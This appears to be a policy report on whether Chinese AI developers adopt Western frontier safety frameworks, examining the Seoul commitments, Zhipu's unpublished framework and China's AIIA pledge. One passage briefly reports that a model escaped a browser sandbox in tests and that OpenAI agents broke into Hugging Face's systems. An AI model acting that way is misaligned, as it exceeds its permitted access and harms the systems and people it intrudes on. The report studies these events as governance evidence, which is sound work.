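# Whether Chinese AI developers adopt safety norms set by Western frontier labs

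## The norm, the argument it bears on, and how to measure adoption

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The US company Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments turned the practice into an international pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments for short). Companies sign it voluntarily, and a few of the signatories are Chinese.

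Whether Chinese developers test for the same dangers as Western labs and stop at the same points matters in its own right, and it also bears on the dispute over whether US labs should show restraint. Opponents of restraint often argue that a Chinese rival will build whatever a US lab declines to build. Supporters often answer that others follow a careful lab's example, an empirical claim for which China is probably the hardest test.

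### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the published frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. Most are American and none is Chinese, but the practice had already spread beyond the United States to Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

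The documents differ a good deal in detail but share core elements. The developer names the risks that worry it, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each risk, it usually sets a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. It commits to running dangerous-capability tests on some schedule. These tests check whether a model could help with severe harm or could escape human control. The developer also describes safeguards against theft of the model's trained parameters and misuse of the released version, and names the people who decide.

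OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all of these parts. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is at Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

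OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the company's forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. In tests, with guidance from outside or in-house experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It had also paused certain training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. The threshold was not the only cause of these delays, since the two-week pause followed an incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

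Two more models reached the same level that November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI released both to paying ChatGPT users, with tighter default limits on risky cyber requests. OpenAI conceded that the limits made the new models less useful than their predecessor for permitted security work, so the threshold had a real downside for the company. But OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough to proceed. It can also change the rules, and was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

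That latitude is typical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies qualify their most significant actions, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider". The scores measure the documents, not the companies' conduct, and a young field will naturally score poorly against criteria drawn from nuclear power. Still, the norm that Chinese developers might adopt is loose even among Western companies, so the fair benchmark for Chinese developers is what Western companies actually do.

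### From one lab's policy to a pledge between governments

The idea came from METR, which in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. Anthropic (2023) credited the group with inspiring its approach when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", which Anthropic modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous biological material, with stricter requirements at each step up. A week later came METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general version for any developer. METR asked for five things:

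- limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to go on)
- protections
- evaluation procedures
- a planned response, including readiness to pause
- accountability to outsiders

METR presented all this as a first step that labs could take alone, and did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks adequately.

Governments took an interest almost at once. Britain, which was about to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, had been promoting "responsible capability scaling". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed this and said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies. At the summit, on 1 November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive explained the if-then structure of the company's policy: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in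 place. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called such policies a prototype for regulation and invited governments to take the best elements of each. China's government sent a delegation to Bletchley and signed the summit's declaration.

The Seoul commitments followed about six months later. By METR's count, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. METR's index of these frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) among the companies that had signed but not yet published one.

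The norm therefore had at least two routes into China. A Chinese developer could imitate Anthropic's policy, or it could sign a text that governments had presented to it. If most adoption came through the second route, the credit belongs partly to the lab that supplied the prototype and partly to the governments that took it up, and not every Chinese signature should be counted as a response to one company's example. A third route has since opened. As Stelling and colleagues describe, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks its signatories for a framework, and a Californian law requires large frontier developers to publish one. A Chinese company with customers in Europe might write a framework solely because of the European code.

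### "Someone else will build it"

The argument against restraint has a simple form.

1. If lab A declines to build a dangerous system, lab B will build it anyway.
2. The system will do at least as much harm in B's hands as it would have done in A's.
3. Declining costs A money, staff or influence over how the technology develops.
4. A costly act that leaves the harm no smaller is pointless.
5. So it is pointless for A to decline.

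In the American debate, lab B is usually Chinese. Labs have their own version of the argument, in which being in the lead itself helps safety. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, attributes to Anthropic the remark "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this among Calvin's complaints, along with the charge that the company has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow or stop.

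One weak point is the word "anyway", which doesn't specify when. In December 2026 Amodei said that Chinese models were generally six to 12 months behind US models (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If he is right, restraint by all the leading US labs could delay a dangerous capability by about that long, which might give defenders enough time to patch a good deal of software. Restraint by one US lab would delay it much less, because by the same account its American competitors are often only a few months away. Premise 2 looks stronger, at least where the rival publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has put the parameters online, it cannot confine the model's cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

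The reply that matters here disputes premise 1's assumption that B will behave the same way whatever A does. Anthropic rejected this assumption from the start. It hoped that if other frontier labs adopted its policy as a standard, competition would push companies to solve safety problems in a "race to the top". Amodei extended the hope to countries. The reply can succeed even if B still builds the system. Suppose a Chinese lab builds it, but tests it first and adds safeguards that it would otherwise have skipped. Then premise 1 is true, premise 2 is false, and A's example has done some good.

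In its original proposal, METR raised the concern that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. It suggested an escape clause under which a developer might, in some scenarios, continue scaling if it thought the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high, had exhausted other ways of preventing it, and told its staff, its board and the authorities openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. The norm therefore allowed for the "someone else" argument within its first weeks. Following other developers' example can also make a company less careful. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

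The reply holds in a particular case only if three things are true. The rival must act after the example, which is easy to check. It must act at least partly because of the example, which is much harder to check, since two labs that study the same technology may reach the same conclusion independently. And it must accept a constraint. A promise to do what the rival already does, or would have done for commercial reasons, does not affect premises 1 and 2. Published test results are an intermediate case because they don't prevent a developer from releasing a model, but they make it harder to release a dangerous one and claim ignorance.

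### Five steps of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from a signature to a cancelled product, and much of the disagreement about China probably comes from people thinking of different ends of that range. This report uses a five-step scale to measure adoption.

| Step | What counts | Western precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | The company puts its name to a public safety commitment | Sixteen companies at Seoul and four later (METR) |
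| Publish a framework | The company issues its own policy on severe risks | Twelve companies by December 2025 (METR) |
| Set capability thresholds | The policy ties a stated level of dangerous ability to a consequence | Nine of those twelve (METR) |
| Publish test results | The company reports dangerous-capability tests on a named model | Cyber tests on Astra (OpenAI) |
| Hold back a model | The company delays, restricts or cancels a model because of the danger | Delays and limited access for Astra (OpenAI) |

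The second step should be interpreted strictly. METR does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices as a framework, because the summary is not a policy for managing severe risks. A Chinese company's general statement of AI ethics should not count either, for the same reason.

The steps run roughly from least to most demanding, but companies need not take them in order. According to METR, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have frameworks without thresholds, and a developer could publish test results without a framework. A lab whose models are well short of a dangerous level has no reason yet to take the last step and hold a model back, so the fact that it has never delayed a release is weak evidence about what it would do later.

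Similar wording is also weak evidence of adoption, even between two American companies. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk by the example of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a 2025 document, OpenAI defined severe harm in almost the same way, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI may have borrowed the figures, or both companies may have drawn on the same circle of researchers, and we can't tell which from the wording alone. OpenAI removes the doubt in footnotes elsewhere in the same document. One notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and another that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

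An acknowledgement like that is the best documentary evidence of influence. Without one, a researcher can look for testimony from the people who wrote the policy, or for an unusual feature of a Western framework that reappears in a Chinese one but not in any source common to both. The Seoul commitments are an obvious common source, and two companies that paraphrase them will use similar wording even if neither has read the other's policy. Similar wording also doesn't show whether a company runs the tests it describes.

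The Chinese developers include start-ups, large internet companies and a research institute. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, makes the GLM models and has used the name Z.ai abroad since 2025. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax and 01.AI are other start-ups of the same generation. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is the best known of the large internet companies in the field, which also include ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Many of these companies release open-weight models. The Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute, so a count of companies does not include its risk framework.

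## Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

Zhipu, founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University, was the only Chinese company among the first signatories of the Seoul commitments in May 2024. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, describes it as the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, with a market value of $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI also judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026.

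Two years after signing, Zhipu had still not published the framework it had promised.

### What the signatories promised

Signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the pledge, has eight numbered paragraphs on what that framework should explain and how the company should behave. The first four form a sequence:

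1. The developer assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequate safeguards reduce it. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds.
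4. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that level. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

A signatory may define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The other four paragraphs deal with improving these methods, assigning staff and resources, being open with the public, and explaining outsiders' role in assessing the risks.

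Signatories also affirmed a list of current good practices, such as hiring outsiders to attack their models to find flaws and reporting publicly what the models can and can't do. The item on securing model parameters covers only "proprietary and unreleased" ones, so an open-weight developer such as Zhipu could sign and keep releasing its models openly. It would have to stop only if a model crossed one of the company's own thresholds and no safeguard brought the risk back down.

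The pledge includes no penalty and no inspector. One of its clauses might also give a reluctant signatory an excuse, because it limits the pledge to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Zhipu could argue that its models trail the best American ones and so fall outside the definition, but that reading would bind only two or three companies at any time. Cohere, Naver and G42 published frameworks without leading the field, and the promise to publish had a deadline that did not depend on reaching any level of capability.

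The other clause allows a signatory to withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The signatory should still share that information with trusted parties, including its home government. The clause could justify leaving sensitive details out of a framework, but it hardly justifies having no public framework.

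Signatories are supposed to set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". This puts Zhipu in an awkward position because the Chinese government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, the statement that governments issued at the same summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China had signed the equivalent declaration at Bletchley and later signed the one in Paris.

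### Who signed, and who declined

Most of the sixteen original signatories were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The organisers had wanted more Chinese signatories. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they realised the pledge would need support from the second most important country in the field. Singer doesn't name the companies or say why they didn't sign, but cautions that their absence didn't necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

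Zhipu's signature depended on an invitation, which suggests that the norm reached the company through the governments' pledge rather than through direct imitation of an American lab. The signature is therefore evidence of indirect influence. Nothing suggests that Zhipu would have made the same promise after only reading Anthropic's policy.

Writing in late January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign before the Paris summit and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. Two signed ten days later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records an update to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the additions were two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American ones, the chip designer NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. MiniMax makes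 character chatbots and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI, founded by the former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source models.

That made three of the twenty signatories Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never signed the Seoul commitments, though both, like Zhipu, signed the AIIA commitments, a domestic Chinese pledge from December 2024.

The four companies that joined in February 2025 did so three days before the deadline for publishing a framework, so it would be harsh to blame any of them for missing it. Their later actions are more informative. By December 2025, both American companies had published a framework, but neither Chinese company had. NVIDIA's case also shows that a company can publish late, since an earlier version of METR's index listed it among the signatories without a framework.

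### Who has published a framework

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, companies had published twelve frameworks, all of them from the 17 non-Chinese signatories. The table combines METR's count from that month with the notes in its index.

| Position in December 2025 | Chinese signatories | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | None | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
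| Related document only | None | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Neither | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept the promise to publish.

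These numbers are small. If eight of the twenty signatories had failed at random, all three Chinese companies would be among the eight about one time in twenty. This suggests that nationality may matter, but the signatories also differ in size, resources and customers, any of which might matter more.

The result also depends on what counts as keeping the promise. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds as well as publish a framework, and to stop if they could not keep a model's risk below those thresholds. According to METR's breakdown, only six of the nine frameworks with capability thresholds also include conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this stricter test, six of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had kept the core of the promise, compared with none of the three Chinese ones. Chance alone would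 produce a gap like that about a third of the time. So there is fair evidence that the Chinese signatories were less likely to publish any framework, but only weak evidence that they were less likely to publish one with thresholds and halting conditions.

The most recent check on Zhipu is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index grades the safety practices of leading AI companies about twice a year. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June and covers seven of the Seoul signatories. Five of them had published frameworks, while Zhipu and Mistral had not, so none of the seven had changed status since METR's count.

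The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so METR's December list is the latest evidence on those two. No newer framework from any of the three has been found in English, though one published only in Chinese could easily have been missed abroad.

### The conflicting records on Zhipu

Some of the Future of Life Institute's older records suggest that Zhipu did publish a safety framework. In a survey for the July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, Zhipu told the institute that its framework was published and was being implemented. That November, the institute's sheet tracking compliance with the Seoul commitments also listed the framework as published. In the *AI Safety Index* (2025) released in December, the grading sheet has "No safety framework publicly found" in Zhipu's column, while the appendix of survey answers again has Zhipu claiming to have published one. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu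 chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", which matched the institute's own entry.

The November entry was almost certainly carried over from Zhipu's survey answer. It uses nearly the same words as the multiple-choice option Zhipu picked, and the entries for Anthropic and xAI on the same sheet cite the companies' survey responses. The institute's researchers looked for the document in 2025 and did not find it, and METR listed Zhipu as having none. Zhipu's 2026 denial that it had one settles the matter for practical purposes, because a company has little reason to deny having a document that would improve its grade.

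It is less clear why Zhipu answered "published". It may have had an internal framework, and the questionnaire had no option for one that existed but was private. This would fit the institute's recommendations from December 2025, in which it urged Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", as if one already existed, but told DeepSeek and Alibaba to "establish and publish" one. Alternatively, whoever filled in the form may have been thinking of the AIIA commitments, which the institute calls a "commitment framework". Either way, Zhipu had not taken the second step of adoption, since outsiders can't compare a company's conduct with a framework they can't read.

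The word "yet" in Zhipu's 2026 answer comes from the institute's wording of that option. Zhipu added no comment about whether or when it would publish a framework, so the word is not evidence that one is coming.

### Zhipu's other survey answers

Zhipu has answered all three surveys since mid-2025, more than most of its peers have. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not respond in 2026. Zhipu's answers are the fullest public account of what the company says it does about severe risks, but the institute cannot verify them independently.

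| Question | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it published a safety framework? | Yes, implementation in progress | Yes, implementation in progress | No |
| Does it have a plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable? | Yes, internally | No, but working on it | Yes, internally |
| Must it notify anyone if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk? | Yes, the regulator | Yes, the regulator | Yes, the regulator |
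| How many technical staff work mainly on AI safety research? | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than ten |

In July 2025 Zhipu explained that it was withholding its plan because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). That is a poor reason to keep such a plan private. A plan for controlling a dangerous system is most useful before the system exists, when critics can still find mistakes and the developer has time to fix them. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories likewise have to set their thresholds before a model reaches them.

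However, Zhipu gave this reason only for withholding its AGI plan, not for the missing framework, which it claimed at the time to have published. Its answer on AGI was also not unusual. OpenAI chose "Yes, internally" in the same survey too, although it added a link to a public description of its approach, and xAI was still working on a plan.

By July 2026 Zhipu was giving a different reason, that the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still very uncertain. This is true, and a better reason than the first. But American companies face the same uncertainty, and they publish frameworks and revise them later. The Seoul text allows a signatory to change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

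The sequence of Zhipu's answers is also odd. The company said it had a plan in July 2025, that it was still working on one in December, and that it had one the following July. Perhaps different employees filled in the forms, or the company scrapped an early draft. Relying heavily on any single answer would be unwise.

Some of the other answers compare well with those of Western companies. Zhipu says it has a written policy of informing a regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI and xAI had no such policy in 2025. In July 2025 Zhipu reported four of the five emergency measures on the institute's list, including the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. A year later it reported the fifth, a live emergency drill.

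In the July 2025 survey, Zhipu said it had trained a version of its latest model to excel at dangerous tasks involving biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics, to find out how much harm a determined user could do with it. OpenAI and xAI said they had not done this with their latest models. OpenAI explained that it had tested versions willing to comply with harmful requests, which it considered sufficient for a model whose parameters it does not release.

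The difference makes sense, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this kind of training. If Zhipu ran these tests thoroughly, they matter more for the way it releases models than much of what a framework contains. But Zhipu gave no results in the survey, so we can't tell how good the tests were or what it would have done if a model had turned out to be dangerous.

Zhipu's answers about staffing are less encouraging. The institute asked companies about teams that work mainly on technical safety research, and told them to distinguish everyday product safety from longer-term work. In 2025 Zhipu first declined to answer, then named three teams totaling 20 to 30 people. In 2026 it named a single Safety Center with more than ten people, and described its mission as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. The two counts may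 cover different groups, so they don't prove that Zhipu cut its staff. But in 2026 Zhipu mentioned no one working on the severe risks that a framework is supposed to address.

### "Mistral didn't publish either"

One defence of Zhipu is that companies outside China broke the same promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* makes this point, noting that five of the eight signatories without a framework are not Chinese. The closest parallel is Mistral, another start-up from outside the United States, which signed on the same day as Zhipu and also had no framework two years later. Zhipu did, however, answer the 2026 survey and admit that it had no framework.

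This defence works against the charge that Chinese companies are uniquely untrustworthy signatories. It also suggests explanations unrelated to China. For example, an open-weight developer gives up more by promising to stop at a threshold, because it can't tighten the safeguards after release. That might explain some of the reluctance, though Meta published a framework while it was releasing its models' weights.

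The defence is much weaker on whether the norm has reached China. Most non-Chinese signatories did publish, and of the five that did not, IBM and Samsung had at least released related material. Mistral's failure to publish shows that a signature is weak evidence of adoption anywhere, which is a reason to give the three Chinese signatures less credit too.

Publishing a safety framework has some value even if the framework is vague, as Stelling and colleagues found, because outsiders can see when a company weakens it. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the six companies whose frameworks had met the stricter test in December 2025, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Outsiders could see this by comparing the new versions with earlier ones. If Zhipu has internal limits, it could relax them without anyone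 outside the company knowing.

Mistral may also face more pressure than Zhipu to publish a framework in future, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice, which calls for one and is backed by European law. Zhipu has taken no public position on the code, so its Seoul signature is probably its only commitment to publish a framework.

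## The Chinese industry alliance's commitments of December 2024

Most of China's large AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have never signed the Seoul commitments. On 24 December 2024 they signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (the AIIA commitments). *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI, calls the pledge the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety up to that time.

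Seventeen companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models and disclose how they manage risks, but they did not commit to publishing a framework, setting capability thresholds or holding back a dangerous model.

### The alliance and the ministry behind it

The alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. CAICT also tests AI models and helps set China's technical standards for AI.

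A Chinese company that declined to sign would therefore be turning down a body close to the ministry that oversees its industry. Singer argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually follow the government's priorities. The backing also makes a signature harder to interpret, since a company might sign because it takes the risks seriously or because it wants to stay on good terms with the ministry.

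Promises made through the alliance can also become law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials drafted recommendations and an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. According to Singer, the recommendations became the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is only one precedent, but it gives companies a reason to take the wording of a voluntary pledge seriously, since a version of it may later become compulsory.

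### Who signed

Eight of the 17 signatories are developers of well-known general-purpose models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine. The other nine are a mixed group:

- Huawei and the payments company Ant Group
- SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm, AI companies that predate the chatbot boom
- the security company 360
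- two state-owned telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, the second through its AI subsidiary

The list is easy to misread in English because it uses legal names. AGORA's archive copy of the pledge, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu Technology and DeepSeek as "DeepQuest".

In December 2024, Zhipu was the only company that had signed both the alliance's pledge and the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments about six weeks later, so all three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul have also signed the alliance's pledge. The other 14 companies have signed the alliance's pledge instead of the Seoul commitments.

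Two notable start-ups, Moonshot AI and StepFun, did not sign. Both develop large models, and Moonshot had released a reasoning model that, by Singer's account, competed with OpenAI's o1. Their absence doesn't prove indifference to safety. In July 2025 StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by Chinese and foreign experts that called for global and verifiable red lines on how AI systems behave. That goes further than anything in the alliance's pledge, though his signature doesn't bind StepFun.

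### The six commitments beside the Seoul text

The table compares each of the six commitments with the closest promise in the Seoul text. Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find its flaws.

| Commitment | What AIIA signatories promise | Closest promise at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams | Appoint a safety leader and a specialised team; set "realistic safety risk baselines"; adopt appropriate safeguards for open-source releases | Assign roles and resources; set thresholds for intolerable risk and decide in advance what to do at each |
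| II. Testing | Red-team models before release or update, with priority for general abilities and for use in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law | Red-team frontier models for "severe and novel threats", using outsiders as well as staff |
| III. Data | Detect tampering with training data; encrypt operational data and control access to it | None |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, run test break-ins and prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model parameters against hackers and insiders |
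| V. Transparency | Disclose governance measures and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks | Publish a safety framework; report abilities and limits; explain what part outsiders play |
| VI. Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; share the findings | Study risks to society; improve the methods for assessing risk and setting thresholds |

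The Chinese pledge does not require signatories to publish a framework, meaning a single document that explains how they would handle severe risks, though a company could choose to publish one to comply. Commitment V comes closest to such a requirement, since signatories promise to "proactively disclose safety and security governance measures". A company could meet that promise with a few paragraphs on its website. It could tell the public about a model's risks in the model's documentation or terms of service, both of which the commitment lists as suitable places. The pledge also has no deadline like the one at Seoul.

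Whether the pledge requires capability thresholds depends partly on translation, because the "safety risk baseline" in Commitment I could conceivably mean such a threshold. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a repost of CAICT's bilingual announcement of a July 2025 revision that left Commitment I unchanged, gives the Chinese term as 安全风险基线. Here 基线 means a reference line or minimum standard. The drafters did not use the Chinese words for a threshold (阈值) or a red line (红线). The word "realistic" in the official English version translates a phrase that more literally means "in keeping with actual needs".

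A company could thus set a baseline such as "the model must refuse 95% of harmful requests", which is a minimum standard for the model's behaviour rather than a limit on its abilities. Even if baselines can be read to cover dangerous abilities, the pledge would fall short of the third step of adoption, because it does not require signatories to halt or take any other specific action when a model fails to meet the baseline. Signatories promise to have "processes and measures for risk identification and mitigation", but they decide for themselves what those are.

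The pledge goes further than the Seoul commitments in some places. Singer notes that its data and infrastructure requirements are more comprehensive and that it specifically addresses open-source releases. The open-source provision fills a gap for open-weight developers, because the Seoul commitment on security doesn't cover released parameters. But it calls only for "appropriate" safeguards and gives no examples.

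The pledge also covers more models than the Seoul text, which is limited to frontier AI. Under the pledge, a signatory should test a small model for hospitals as well as its flagship, and test again before each update.

That breadth leaves less attention for severe risks. The five fields singled out for testing are ones where paying customers use AI, and in most of them the likely failures are wrong answers and leaked data. The list doesn't include biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and Commitments III and IV are mostly ordinary information security. A company that sells AI to banks would need to encrypt data and prepare for break-ins even if it hadn't signed the commitments.

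### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model and finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should already have a threshold for this danger, so it first checks whether the model has crossed it. If it has, the developer looks for safeguards and estimates the risk that would remain. This is hard for an open-weight model because a filter on the company's own website doesn't affect copies that other people run. The developer might have to retrain the model without the dangerous material, or offer it only through its own servers. If no safeguard brings the risk below the threshold, the developer must not release the model or develop it further. It should tell the public how it applied its rules, and share details too sensitive to publish with trusted parties,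 including its home government.

Under the AIIA commitments of December 2024, the developer might not discover the problem, since biology is not among the testing priorities. If it does, its safety team should follow whatever process the company has for reducing risks. The developer should take "appropriate" measures before releasing the parameters, and should inform the public of potential risks. It can then release the model with a warning in the documentation. Critics could reasonably say that this violates the spirit of the pledge, which also mentions "AI for good", but they would struggle to name a clause that the company had broken.

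The revised version of July 2025 narrows the gap with a new promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". On a natural reading, a company that knowingly released the model would break that promise. But the revision doesn't define a high-risk scenario or mention biological weapons, and it still doesn't explicitly require the developer to stop if its preventive measures fail.

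The two pledges differ less in practice than in wording. Zhipu has signed both but has published no thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether a given finding required it to halt. Chinese law may also restrict the release, regardless of what the company has signed.

### Did the alliance follow Seoul?

Singer believes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. He points to their similar promises and "sometimes identical language." In both, companies regulate themselves and promise red-teaming, openness about what models can and can't do, and research into the risks of large models. He also sees a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, shortly before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration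 in November 2023. Singer argues that an idea with visible Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy in Chinese policymaking.

The texts offer some support for this. The most telling similarity is probably a promise that has little to do with safety. Seoul signatories promised to develop and deploy AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges", and AIIA signatories promise to do so in ways that help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society". This is an odd promise to find in a safety pledge, and the AIIA drafters are unlikely to have come up with it independently. They may not have taken it from Seoul, however, since seven American companies gave the White House an almost identical promise in July 2023, and the Chinese wording is if anything closer to that one. The phrase is therefore better evidence of borrowing from Western pledges in general than from the Seoul text in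 particular.

The form of the pledge can be explained without foreign influence, since the alliance had been organising pledges since at least 2020, before any Western lab had a frontier safety framework. Concordia AI, which also compared the two texts, noted that both require transparency and basic safety research, but did not claim that one came from the other.

CAICT's conduct after the signing is stronger evidence. In early 2025 CAICT, which is under a Chinese ministry, asked the 17 signatories to report by 15 March on how they were carrying out the pledge, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. According to Concordia AI, it cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy when it encouraged the companies to share their methods of evaluating risk. This is direct influence from the two American labs rather than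 influence through a summit. But it came after the signing, so it doesn't show what shaped the December text, and CAICT cited the policies in connection with methods of evaluation, not with halting.

Singer suggests an economic reason why drafters who knew the Western texts would leave out red lines, the core of the Seoul commitments. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and its government was still worried about the lasting effects of its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. Red lines might have looked like overregulation when the government wanted to signal that it welcomed AI.

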